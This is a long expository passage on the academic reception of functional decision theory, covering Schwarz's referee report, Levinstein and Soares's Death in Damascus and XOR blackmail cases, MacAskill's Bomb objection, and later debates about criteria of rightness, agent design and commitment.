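Schwarz more recently criticised attempts to solve the problem by adding impossible worlds, in *Logical omniscience*. He imagines making a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two moves. He knows the rules and could follow each step if someone pointed it out. It is implausible, he argues, that he believed in some impossible situation where his move was safe, because nobody can say what that situation would be like. He had all the information he needed but had failed to put it together. He thinks models that divide a person's beliefs into separate fragments are more promising but still too crude. People can often combine two or three facts but not seven or eight, and he knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this.

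His four references are to works by Lewis, Benson Mates and Robert Stalnaker, and none is about logical induction. He knew at least some of MIRI's work, because he had refereed the FDT paper. But he wants a model of how people store and retrieve information, and he warns against assuming that they store it as sentences. Logical induction assigns probabilities to sentences, so he may have left it out because it answers a different question. A blog post with four references is also weak evidence about what other philosophers have read.

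## Two papers submitted to philosophy journals

By 2017 MIRI's researchers had written two papers on FDT for academic readers. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a long exposition of the theory, and Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus* with the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein. One philosophy journal rejected the exposition after review. *The Journal of Philosophy* published *Cheating Death in Damascus* in May 2020.

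Journals normally keep referees' reports private, but Schwarz made his report on the FDT paper public because Yudkowsky and Soares were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory had made so little headway among philosophers.

### Schwarz's report on the FDT paper

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says he advised the journal, which he doesn't name, to allow a resubmission with major revisions. The editors rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after one round of revision. Schwarz found this understandable, although he thought a few more rounds would probably have made the paper publishable.

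He expects a philosophy paper to make a significant point, be clearly written, place itself correctly in the existing literature, and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought this one met only the first of these standards. He didn't count his own disagreement with FDT against it, since he is rarely convinced by the arguments in published papers either.

Schwarz's main complaint about clarity concerned what FDT asks an agent to suppose. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an agent might see that the second box is empty. The natural view is that she would get nothing if she took only that box, because she can't fill it. But if FDT *recommended* taking only that box, the predictor would probably have foreseen her choice and put in the million. Schwarz found that Yudkowsky and Soares often wrote as if these two suppositions had the same outcome.

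Schwarz argued that if they really meant to ask about the act, FDT would be a special case of CDT as Stalnaker, Joyce and others define it, combined with a surprising claim about what "if" means in English. One-boxers' winnings are not evidence for that claim. He accepted that people can sometimes reason backwards from a choice to what a reliable predictor must have foreseen, but thought this reading less natural. He recommended dropping the claims about acts and defining the theory entirely by what FDT outputs.

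The same confusion affected the claim to have borrowed Joyce's representation theorem. Besides worrying that impossible suppositions make probabilities incoherent, Schwarz pointed out that Joyce's theorem requires an act to be certain on the supposition used to evaluate it. FDT can break this condition. For example, on the supposition that FDT recommends refusing to pay blackmailers, a good predictor would probably not threaten the agent, so she would probably not perform the act of refusing. Schwarz would have passed a paper without such a theorem, but he objected to claiming one that didn't fit.

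Schwarz wrote that FDT closely resembles Fisher's theory and Gauthier's in *Morals by Agreement*, and that the paper mentioned neither. The preprint by Yudkowsky and Soares names Gauthier only in a list of "reminiscent" ideas, and cites a 1994 article rather than the book. The refereed text may have differed from the preprint, or Schwarz may have meant the book specifically. He wanted to know how FDT relates to the earlier proposals, so a name in a list would not have satisfied him.

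Schwarz was harshest about the paper's treatment of rival theories, and called its criticisms of CDT and EDT "largely unoriginal, superficial, or mistaken". Yudkowsky and Soares faulted EDT over medical cases like the smoking lesion, but the philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price had argued that such cases would have to be highly unusual. Yudkowsky and Soares also claimed that an EDT agent who is certain she will do something must do it. Schwarz could only guess that they reasoned that the alternatives have probability zero, so their value is undefined, and any number beats an undefined value. Many people deny that zero probability makes an option's value undefined, and Schwarz saw no reason to believe that a number beats an undefined value.

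Schwarz also questioned the claim that FDT "outperforms" both rivals. The most careful version of the claim covers only "fair" dilemmas, where the outcome depends solely on the agent's actual and counterfactual behaviour in that dilemma. A causal decision theorist will answer that Newcomb's problem isn't fair in this sense, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz found no neutral standard by which FDT always wins.

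Highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, and Schwarz thought this paper was rejected mainly because it was not clear and accurate enough. He denied that the journal had rejected it because its authors were outsiders or because it broke some obscure academic convention. His account is good evidence of his own reasons and is consistent with his advice to invite another revision, but it is weaker evidence of the editors' reasons, since he was not an editor. In an October 2022 comment, he suggested that the "hubris" with which people usually defend FDT was another obstacle to its acceptance among philosophers. He called this anecdotal, and it concerns the theory's general reception, not the journal's decision.

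### Death in Damascus with a price

Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem, so Levinstein and Soares looked for cases where they expected more agreement. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, they begin with a version of Gibbard and Harper's problem in which escape costs money. Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. She values her life at $1,000 and will die only if she and Death are in the same city. Death chose his city yesterday, using a perfect prediction of her choice, and he can't change it. The payoffs are these:

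| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999 | −$1 |

Suppose she starts out 90% confident that she will stay. She is then also 90% confident that Death will be in Damascus. Under CDT his location doesn't depend on what she does now, so she uses the same probabilities for both acts:

Stay: 0.9 × $0 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $100.

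Flee: 0.9 × $999 + 0.1 × (−$1) = $899.

Fleeing looks much better. But once she notices this, she should become more confident that she will flee, and therefore that Death will be in Aleppo. Her calculation is out of date as soon as she finishes it. According to Joyce, and to Arntzenius in a similar proposal, she should keep revising her beliefs until the calculation no longer gives her a reason to change them. If s is her probability of staying, this happens when

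(1 − s) × $1,000 = s × $1,000 − $1,

so s = 0.5005. Both acts then seem to be worth $499.50.

Joyce thinks she may do either at this point. Arntzenius thinks the calculation determines only what she should believe she will do. Levinstein and Soares assume that she tosses a mental coin weighted to match her probabilities, and that Death can predict how it lands. She stays slightly more than half the time and flees the rest. She always dies, and she also loses a dollar when she flees.

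Under EDT she stays, because she is certain to die given either choice, and she gets $0 if she stays but −$1 if she flees. FDT gives the same figures, but because Death's forecast depends on the output of her decision algorithm.

Wasting a dollar is only a minor problem for CDT, so Levinstein and Soares present a case with higher stakes, taken from Ahmed's 2014 article "Dicing with Death". Fleeing is now free, but the agent can pay $1 for a truly random coin that will choose her city. Death can predict whether she buys the coin, but not how it will land.

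Under CDT, the values of staying and fleeing always add up to $1,000, so at least one of them is worth $500 or more. The coin gives her an even chance of being in a different city from Death, so it is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499, and she turns it down and dies. Under both EDT and FDT, staying and fleeing are each worth $0, so she buys the coin.

Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even a committed defender of CDT would refuse the coin in practice. They concede in a footnote that some other version of CDT might recommend buying it. Yudkowsky and Soares had also used Ahmed's case, and Schwarz objected in his referee report that most causal decision theorists don't think CDT gets it wrong. So at least one referee did not agree as Levinstein and Soares had hoped.

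### An act that is best but causally dominated

Levinstein and Soares devised *Death on Olympus* as a problem for every standard version of CDT. The agent can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo for free, or she can pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she escapes Death, she lives for ever, which is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she talks with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. After the cost of the climb, dying on Olympus is worth $500 and surviving there is worth −$1.

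| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, climbing the mountain pays less than going to either city. Both cities therefore causally dominate the mountain, and a CDT agent never climbs, however she deliberates. She goes to one of the cities, where Death is waiting, and gets nothing. An FDT agent reasons that Death will be wherever her algorithm sends her, so she compares $0 for each city with $500 for the mountain, and climbs. An EDT agent also climbs, because each act is evidence of where Death will be.

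Levinstein and Soares conclude that CDT overlooks a kind of dependence that matters to the decision. The only exception they recognise is Spohn's version of CDT, which recommends one-boxing.

A causal decision theorist can reply that taking one box in Newcomb's problem is also a dominated act that tends to leave people richer, and that two-boxers have defended dominance there for decades. When the climber meets Death on Olympus, she would, in the causal sense, have lived for ever had she stayed in Damascus. Someone who takes both boxes because of this kind of fact can refuse to climb for the same reason. The new case differs in that following dominance brings no reward at all, whereas a two-boxer usually leaves with $1,000.

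### XOR blackmail

The cases about Death count against CDT but not EDT. To argue against EDT, Levinstein and Soares use XOR blackmail, named after the logician's term for "exactly one of the two". A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000, and sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

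- The house has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains all this. She receives it and has to decide whether to pay.

Under EDT, paying has a value of −$1,000, since she can infer from paying that the house is sound. Refusing has a value of −$1,000,000, since she can infer from refusing that the house is infested. She therefore pays, although paying has no effect on the termites. Under CDT she refuses, because the infestation doesn't depend on her act and paying costs an extra $1,000 whether or not there are termites.

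FDT agrees with CDT here. The predictor's decision to send the letter depends on the output of the agent's algorithm, but the termites don't. If t is the probability of termites, Levinstein and Soares calculate:

Pay: −$1,001,000 × t − $1,000 × (1 − t).

Refuse: −$1,000,000 × t.

Refusing is $1,000 better for every value of t. But the formula for paying is slightly wrong, because it subtracts $1,000 even when no letter arrives. If the agent would pay, an accurate predictor won't write to her when the house has termites, so she never loses $1,001,000. Schwarz had criticized a similar mismatch in the FDT paper, where supposing that FDT recommends an act can mean supposing that the agent never gets to perform it.

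The verdict survives the correction. Suppose that 10% of houses have termites:

| | Termites (10%) | No termites (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who would pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 | −$100,900 |
| Someone who would refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing | −$100,000 |

Among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose far less than those who refuse, but among all homeowners, those who would refuse do better by $900 on average. Being willing to pay only changes who gets a letter and doesn't protect anyone's house. Defenders and critics of EDT disagree about which of these comparisons should guide the woman who has received the letter.

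Levinstein and Soares prefer this case to the smoking lesion because the tickle defence, which appeals to an agent's knowledge of her own desires, doesn't apply. The woman can't work out from self-knowledge whether she has termites, since the predictor's letter ties the answer to what she does.

XOR blackmail also shows that FDT is not EDT under another name, which would be a reasonable suspicion after the cases about Death. The verdicts compare as follows:

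| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in Damascus | Stay or flee | Stay | Stay |
| Random coin | Don't buy | Buy | Buy |
| Death on Olympus | Don't climb | Climb | Climb |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

### Where FDT's own verdict is unclear

Two further cases are harder for FDT. In a problem from the philosopher Andy Egan, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it, and she would much rather live with psychopaths than die. Levinstein and Soares treat psychopathy as depending on what a person would do in various situations. Her algorithm's output then helps determine whether she is a psychopath, so under FDT she does not press the button. If psychopathy instead influenced her actions directly rather than through her reasoning, they would have to model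 the case differently.

They discuss that second structure in Joyce's *Murder Lesion*, where an agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30, and not shooting 0. One person in five has a lesion that steadies the nerves but makes the hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss, while 10% of those without it shoot, and they always hit.

Before she considers what her choice reveals about whether she has the lesion, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so it looks good. But two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so under EDT shooting is worth about −16.7 and she doesn't shoot. Under CDT, on Joyce's account, becoming more inclined to shoot makes her more confident that she has the lesion. She stops revising her beliefs when she thinks the probability that she has it is 25%, because shooting is then worth exactly 0.

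At first sight, FDT gives the same answer as CDT. But a lesion can't change the output of a mathematical function, so Levinstein and Soares argue that the story doesn't explain how the lesion influences anyone who follows FDT. They fill this gap by supposing that, with probability y, a hard-wired impulse makes the agent shoot or abstain regardless of what FDT recommends. FDT's advice matters only in the remaining cases, so recommending "shoot" adds 2 − 2y on average across all cases, and FDT recommends shooting.

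*Cheating Death in Damascus* accepts that people who shoot in *Murder Lesion* may do worse on average than people who don't, but attributes this to factors outside FDT's control. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem explain why they miss out on the million in much the same way. MIRI's post announcing the paper, *New paper* (18 March 2017), claimed that FDT gains more utility than all earlier theories in every case considered. In *Murder Lesion*, that claim depends on which results are credited to the agent's choice.

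### From conference paper to journal article

Soares and Levinstein presented the paper at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle in May 2017. They then prepared an anonymised draft for a journal, and the article was published in 2020 with Levinstein's name first.

The abstracts of the workshop version and the journal draft both state that EDT and CDT "face fatal counterexamples". The published abstract drops the word "fatal", which weakens the claim considerably, since most theories in philosophy face counterexamples and still have defenders. It also omits the drafts' closing acknowledgment that a full specification of FDT would need a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms. The public record doesn't show whether referees, editors or the authors wanted these changes.

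In the workshop version, Death predicts the agent's choice by running a copy or near copy of her decision procedure, but in the journal draft he may use any reliable method, even an appointment book that lists where she will be. The journal draft limits this account with an example in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and a predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this also takes both boxes, because the forecast doesn't depend on her algorithm. Levinstein and Soares admit that they need a general theory to distinguish the appointment book case from the eye colour case. The journal draft's account covers more predictors than the earlier one, but it depends more on this missing theory.

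The two versions also credit earlier work differently. The workshop version describes FDT as a generalisation of Dai's UDT and a successor to Yudkowsky's TDT. It credits XOR blackmail to a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, and credits Andrew Critch with the remark that a decision procedure is not local to one's own mind. The journal draft replaces the references to Dai, Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein with "citation redacted" but still names Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier.

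Authors remove such references so that referees can't tell who wrote a paper. Anyone who read only the draft would have seen the academic theories related to FDT but not the LessWrong theories it developed from. Removing the references did little to hide who wrote the paper, since MIRI had already put it online with its title and authors. In a 2026 discussion on LessWrong, one commenter added that the published article mentions UDT1.1 only indirectly and that the theory it describes works more like Dai's original version.

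XOR blackmail and the idea of subjunctive dependence therefore passed from MIRI to an academic journal, as the workshop version documents. The paper also draws on academic philosophy, using work by Gibbard and Harper and by Joyce, along with cases from Ahmed and Egan.

### What acceptance by a journal proves

The Damascus paper avoids several of the faults that Schwarz found in the FDT paper. Its main formula clearly supposes a different output of the algorithm rather than a different act. It makes no claim to Joyce's representation theorem, and it works through Joyce's account of unstable choices in detail before rejecting it. It also had an academic philosopher as a co-author. The two papers went through different reviews, and chance plays a large part when journals reject nearly all submissions, so the comparison can't show how much any one of these differences mattered. It does show that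 neither MIRI's authorship nor the subject of FDT ruled out acceptance.

Editors, usually on referees' advice, publish arguments they judge worth discussing, whether or not they believe them, as Schwarz's remark about published papers illustrates. The philosopher William MacAskill, who had read a revised version of the Damascus paper, wrote in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that many people in the online community took FDT very seriously but academic decision theorists did not.

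Even co-authoring a paper on FDT doesn't prove that someone accepts the theory. A 2026 blog post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, included a joke about how few academic decision theorists adopt FDT, which originally allowed for one, Levinstein. A correction now states that he doesn't adopt it and that the number is probably zero, but it doesn't quote Levinstein or cite a source. One reply on LessWrong objected to counting only academics, since some accomplished philosophers now work at AI companies and other organisations outside universities.

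Levinstein's staff profile at the University of Illinois, the closest source to a statement of his own, describes him as a proponent "(on some days)" of functional decision theory. The profile is undated and written in the third person. It lists current funding from a programme of FTX, the cryptocurrency company that went bankrupt in November 2022, so it was probably written around that year. His curriculum vitae (Levinstein 2023) lists later papers on decision theory, including "Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich", but a title doesn't show which theory he holds. The profile is compatible with the blogger's correction, because Levinstein may have changed his mind by 2026 or may only ever have found the theory attractive on some days.

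## The arguments between philosophers and defenders of functional decision theory

Most of the argument about FDT has been on blogs and forums, where philosophers and the theory's defenders can answer each other. MacAskill wrote his critique after Carl Shulman suggested it as a quick way to understand why the two groups disagree. Like Schwarz, he objects to what followers of FDT would do in particular cases and to the claim that they do better than everyone else.

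### Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines an agent who must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times, and left a note saying that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor, so she has no reputation to protect.

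Under CDT and EDT she pays the $100. Under FDT she takes Left. Suppose that avoiding this death is worth D dollars to her. Before the prediction, the two policies have these expected costs:

Take Right: $100.

Take Left: 10⁻²⁴ × D.

Left is the cheaper policy unless D is more than $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. If D is $1 billion, the risk of burning costs her a millionth of a billionth of a dollar. Few people live as if no sum could justify any risk of burning, but someone who did would pay the $100 under FDT too.

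MacAskill thinks every plausible decision theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. An agent who is certain what each act would bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. Followers of FDT break this principle in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where they leave behind a visible $1,000. But they usually get a million dollars, which they probably would not have found if they were disposed to take both boxes. A follower of FDT who sees the bomb has gained nothing from her disposition, because hers is the one case in a trillion trillion that the predictor got wrong.

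Demski, who had read a draft, replied that the agent who takes Left and dies is like a gambler who accepts a bet at excellent odds and loses. He thinks that anyone who states a decision problem should also say how agents come to face it, and should judge a policy by everything that might have happened. If the problem were only that Left kills and Right costs $100, with no predictor, a follower of FDT would pay the $100 like anyone else.

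The comparison is incomplete because the agent in front of the bomb, unlike a gambler who can no longer recover her stake, has lost nothing yet and can still walk away by paying $100. The odds the agent faced beforehand give her a reason to take Left only if a policy's earlier value determines what she should do now, which MacAskill denies.

He also doubted that earlier beliefs are a sensible standard in general. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but tasted both and preferred hummus. She should eat hummus, even though avocado was the better choice by her earlier beliefs. Demski answered that a policy can respond to what she learns. Even by her earlier beliefs, "eat whichever I turn out to like" is a better policy than "always eat avocado". This answer works for sandwiches because nobody has acted on a prediction of what she would do after tasting them.

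Bomb depends on a rare error by the predictor, but critics can object to FDT without one. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog imagines that everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is 99.9% accurate wakes only the people he expects to cut off one of their own legs thirty years later, for no benefit. Under FDT, an agent who has been awake for thirty years cuts off her leg.

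This case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker problem, except that nobody asked for the leg or gains from it. Keeping to the policy looks much less attractive when there is no rescuer to betray. That fits Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation of why some philosophers would pay the driver, but it doesn't support their theory.

### Could the agent be the simulation?

MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent saw, and a commenter used to working with UDT pointed out that the answer depends on it. If the simulated agent saw an empty Left, it took Left, as anyone would. In that case, a real agent who sees a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake. The predictor never simulated her reaction to a bomb, so under UDT she pays the $100.

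If the simulation saw a bomb, an agent who sees one can't tell whether she is the simulation. An agent who cares only about herself may take Right, reasoning that the simulation will end as soon as it chooses, so only the real agent has anything to lose. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking any person in them as "me". The commenter thought this was a problem for applying UDT to people, but not to AI, since there seems to be no point in giving an AI such values.

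A LessWrong reply to Bentham's Bulldog shows why these selfish values cause trouble. In its example, a man is copied exactly, and one of the two may choose between one scoop of ice cream for himself and two scoops for the other. Before the copying, the man wants whoever gets the choice to pick the two scoops for the other. Afterwards, if the chooser has these values and follows CDT, he takes the one scoop for himself.

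Bentham's Bulldog rejects the suggestion that he might be a simulation, because he knows that he is conscious and the story can stipulate that the simulation isn't. Another reader replied that if an agent can notice this difference, it can affect her choice, and the simulation will then predict her badly. But a predictor might be accurate without simulating anyone, and then the agent has no reason to wonder whether she is a simulation. Even where the simulation argument works, it does little to favor FDT over CDT, because a follower of CDT can also use it if she cares what happens to the real agent, as in Neal's argument about Newcomb's problem.

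### Blackmail and two ways of keeping score

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a case called *Blackmail*, in which Donald has done something that would ruin him if it became public, and Stormy can demand money to keep quiet. In the starkest version, she asks for $1, once. She is extremely good at predicting how people will respond and rarely threatens those who would refuse. Donald is certain he will never be in such a position again. He pays if he follows CDT and refuses if he follows FDT. Schwarz calls refusing insane, but concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

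Suppose that ruin would cost Donald $1,000,000 and that Stormy misjudges one person in ten million. His expected losses are:

| | Before Stormy decides whom to threaten | Once she has threatened him |
|---|---|---|
| He would pay | About $1 | $1 |
| He would refuse | About $0.10 | $1,000,000 |

The example works only if Stormy's judgment is about this accurate. If she misjudged one person in a thousand, a policy of refusing would cost $1,000 on average, and Donald would pay under FDT as well.

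Yudkowsky and Soares have something like the first column in mind when they claim that followers of FDT do better. Schwarz prefers to compare how well theories do across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them, which favours the second column. He admits he can't prove his test is the right one. Using either test means already taking a view on whether Donald should get credit for the threats he would have avoided, so neither is neutral.

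MacAskill found several standards of success in the FDT paper, including an agent's utility over her lifetime, her average utility if she faced the same dilemma repeatedly, and her results in "fair" dilemmas. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that anyone would be glad to learn that a beloved daughter followed FDT. MacAskill replied that this depends on the world she lives in, because if people there burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope she followed any other theory.

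Defenders on LessWrong answer that for any theory, one can invent a world that punishes its followers, so such worlds don't show which theory is right. Bentham's Bulldog thinks Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way. He describes a predictor who gives a million dollars to anyone who *would* take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and nothing to anyone who would take one. But a follower of FDT who knew about this prize could consider it when choosing her policy for Newcomb's problem, and take both boxes if that paid more overall. She couldn't avoid punishment by changing her policy if people punished her for following FDT itself, whatever she did.

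Bentham's Bulldog also argues that EDT's followers do better in the smoking lesion problem, since people who abstain have better health on average. One reply considers a population made up entirely of EDT's followers, with smoking worth +1 and cancer −10. If 30% of them have the lesion and all of those get cancer, the average is −3 when everyone abstains and −2 when everyone smokes. Abstaining doesn't make the lesion rarer, so EDT's apparent advantage comes from comparing smokers with abstainers who were healthier to begin with.

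### Procreation

Schwarz's second case is harder for FDT's defenders. A man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows that it would make his life miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Let a happy life be worth 100, a miserable one 60 and never existing 0, and suppose there is an even chance that his father would have stayed childless if FDT had recommended it. Under FDT, the son compares:

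Have a child: 60.

Stay childless: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50.

He has the child and is miserable. Under CDT, he takes his own existence as settled, compares 100 with 60, and stays childless.

Donald avoids threats because of his own disposition, whereas the son exists because of his father's. The father had already chosen before anyone could shape the son's disposition, so even an engineer who wanted the son to do as well as possible over his whole life would have no reason to make him follow FDT.

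A commenter objected that if father and son are certain to choose alike, the story needs an endless line of miserable fathers. If they are only likely to choose alike, followers of FDT at least have a better chance of existing. Schwarz replied that he had meant the uncertain version and saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT's followers do better in it. If existing counts as a gain, they do gain, since their families continue while the families of CDT's followers die out. But a son who follows CDT and had a father who followed FDT does best, like the rare defector in Dai's cooperative population.

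### Which algorithm is a calculator running?

To apply FDT, an agent needs to know whether a predictor is running her algorithm. MacAskill doubts there is any fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it prints a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means "negative" there too, the two machines run different algorithms. If it means "positive", they run the same algorithm in different notation. Nothing in the machines determines which description is correct.

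Many accounts of computation also imply that a physical process runs many algorithms at once. MacAskill suggests that part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm, in which case the agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice.

One reader answered that the philosopher David Chalmers's account of computation already handles the calculators, which run the same algorithm with different labels. Another proposed a test based on what an agent can infer. Suppose her twin runs on a version of the programming language C in which capital and small letters are swapped. She can prove that translating a program between this version and ordinary C never changes what it does, so if she assumes that she cooperates, she can infer that her twin does too.

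This works well for exact copies written in a different notation. Bentham's Bulldog asks about agents that are similar but not identical, such as a brother or the next version of the same AI model. If FDT's defenders measure the link between such agents by correlation, he argues, the theory becomes an updateless form of EDT, and its followers abstain from smoking in the lesion problem. Counting only correlations with other algorithms doesn't avoid this result, because he can add a program that checks people for the lesion, damages the health of those who have it, and makes them more likely to smoke. Followers of the revised theory would again abstain.

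Demski accepts that the problem is serious but thinks philosophers need facts about computation anyway, for example to say which organisms are suffering. People who think that minds are computations have to agree, but others can reject the argument.

MacAskill thinks most predictors would not run anyone's algorithm and would rely on something more like the eye colour in Levinstein and Soares's example. Followers of FDT would then take both boxes. He objects that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her forecast. Demski replied that it isn't clear anyone should want to one-box against a predictor with such a weak method.

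MacAskill also thinks that any line between a predictor and a mere regularity would be arbitrary. Suppose a physical condition makes people take one box and also causes money to appear in it. Under FDT they should take both. Now suppose someone observes the condition and puts in the money herself. If she is sophisticated enough to count as a predictor, FDT recommends taking one box instead, so its recommendation must change at some exact point between the two cases. Demski answered that small changes can reverse any theory's recommendation, as when one option is worth 1 and another 0.999. But those options are almost equally good when the recommendation changes. If dependence is all or nothing, crossing MacAskill's line turns a $1,000 gain from taking both boxes into a loss of nearly a million. Allowing degrees of dependence would remove the jump, but measuring them requires an account of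 logical counterfactuals, which FDT lacks.

### Judging an act and designing an agent

The two groups may be answering different questions. Philosophers distinguish a *criterion of rightness*, which is a standard for judging acts, from a *decision procedure*, which is a method for choosing them. In MacAskill's chess example, a player wins by checkmating her opponent, but "checkmate your opponent" doesn't tell her how to open the game. MacAskill reads CDT and EDT as criteria. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue that FDT is a good procedure, so he finds it odd that they treat the three as rivals.

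He prefers what he calls Global CDT, which evaluates acts, rules and characters each by their expected effects. On this view, defecting may be the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for instance because other people can tell who cooperates.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, similarly thinks that much of the philosophers' lack of interest comes from a disagreement about which questions are interesting and what words like "right" mean. He says most causal decision theorists would agree that they should stop doing the right thing if they could, and instead become the kind of person it is better to be.

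In November 2019, Shlegeris answered readers' questions in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, speaking for himself and not for MIRI. He found MacAskill's and Schwarz's criticisms unpersuasive and guessed that philosophers are less interested in which theory would have good results if someone built an agent that used it. A reader sympathetic to CDT largely agreed. The reader didn't think anyone should build AI systems that always act as CDT recommends, and knew of no other CDT supporter who did.

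A defender of MIRI's work then rejected the diagnosis. He said that its researchers care primarily about the criterion, and that what makes a decision good is the same in a brain and in a machine, just as arithmetic is the same for people and calculators. He also placed MIRI, along with Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham, in a tradition that the philosopher Preston Greene calls "success-first" decision theory. If he is right, philosophers themselves disagree about whether success determines what is rational, and the dispute isn't simply between academic philosophers and LessWrong.

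The same issue came up in a long debate between Bentham's Bulldog and Heighn, who had answered MacAskill in *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021). In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, Bentham's Bulldog reduces the debate to four disagreements. The first is whether the rational act can differ from what the best type of agent would do.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves has a simpler explanation for the lack of interest. She said in an interview that nobody had written up the online theories as precisely and rigorously as is usual for CDT and EDT, so it was unclear whether they were competitors at all.

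A later conversation, published in Bensinger (2021), *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, supports her. It was between MIRI researchers and Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had funded MIRI. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, had taken FDT to be roughly an updateless version of CDT. Demski told him that FDT might or might not be updateless. Bensinger thought the paper was meant to present FDT as updateless but neutral between causal and evidential reasoning, and had failed to make the neutrality clear. Garrabrant thought the paper was mainly about whether an agent should think "I am an algorithm" or "I am a physical object".

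Demski said that almost everyone who had thought hard about the subject agreed that an agent controls the policy of those who "sufficiently resemble" her. Beckstead asked how he could estimate, even in principle, how many extra votes his own vote brings his favoured candidate. Demski would ask how strongly other people's decisions correlate with Beckstead's, after setting aside some of what Beckstead knows. That is an evidential answer, and Bentham's Bulldog objects that a defender of FDT who gives it has turned the theory into updateless EDT.

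### Which agents to build, and which will arise

CDT recommends building an agent that uses something close to FDT, but not FDT itself. A programmer who follows CDT has reason to write a one-boxing agent only if the predictor has yet to inspect the program. If the predictor has already made its forecast, nothing she writes can change it, so she has no reason to make her agent leave the $1,000.

LessWrong writers call the resulting theory "Son of CDT". They find it ugly because an agent's decision to take a forecast into account depends on whether the predictor made it before or after the agent adopted the theory. The reader sympathetic to CDT didn't see why ugliness in a procedure should count against the criterion that recommends it. MacAskill expects the best design to be messier than any of these theories, since it depends on the agent's computing power and on which predictors exist.

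Which agents will arise without a designer is a further question. Schwarz grants that situations like Blackmail and the Prisoner's Dilemma have come up often in human evolution, and that people who cooperated or refused threats may have done well. But natural selection could have produced such people by changing what they care about. Suppose two clones each get 5 years in prison if both confess and 1 year if neither does. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. A selfish follower of CDT confesses. One who cares about her clone's years in prison as much as her own considers the total, which is 10 years if one or both confess and 2 years if neither does. For her, staying silent is never worse and may save 8 years.

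In the same way, a Donald who would rather be ruined than give in will refuse to pay under CDT. Such people would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks the problem almost never arises. The success of cooperative or vengeful people is therefore no evidence for FDT. An engineer who wants a machine to pursue her own goals has less freedom than evolution, since she may not want to give it a taste for revenge.

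### A theory of commitment

In July 2026 a writer on LessWrong proposed that defenders of FDT stop presenting their work as a theory of rational choice. Both sides agree that a person who could bind herself in advance to refuse a blackmailing predictor should do so. The writer suggests that she commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. This "great commitment" is supposed to lead to the same choices as FDT, without the claim that those choices are rational. Decision theory would then be the study of rational choices, and "commitment theory" would be the study of when people should bind their future selves to irrational ones.

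The proposal includes a gentler version of Bomb in which taking Right means spending a few hours cleaning up glitter. The agent sees the bomb, is terrified and longs to take Right, but she takes Left out of loyalty to her earlier self. The writer wants to make this choice understandable to people who can't accept that it is rational, but leaves open whether a real person could make it.

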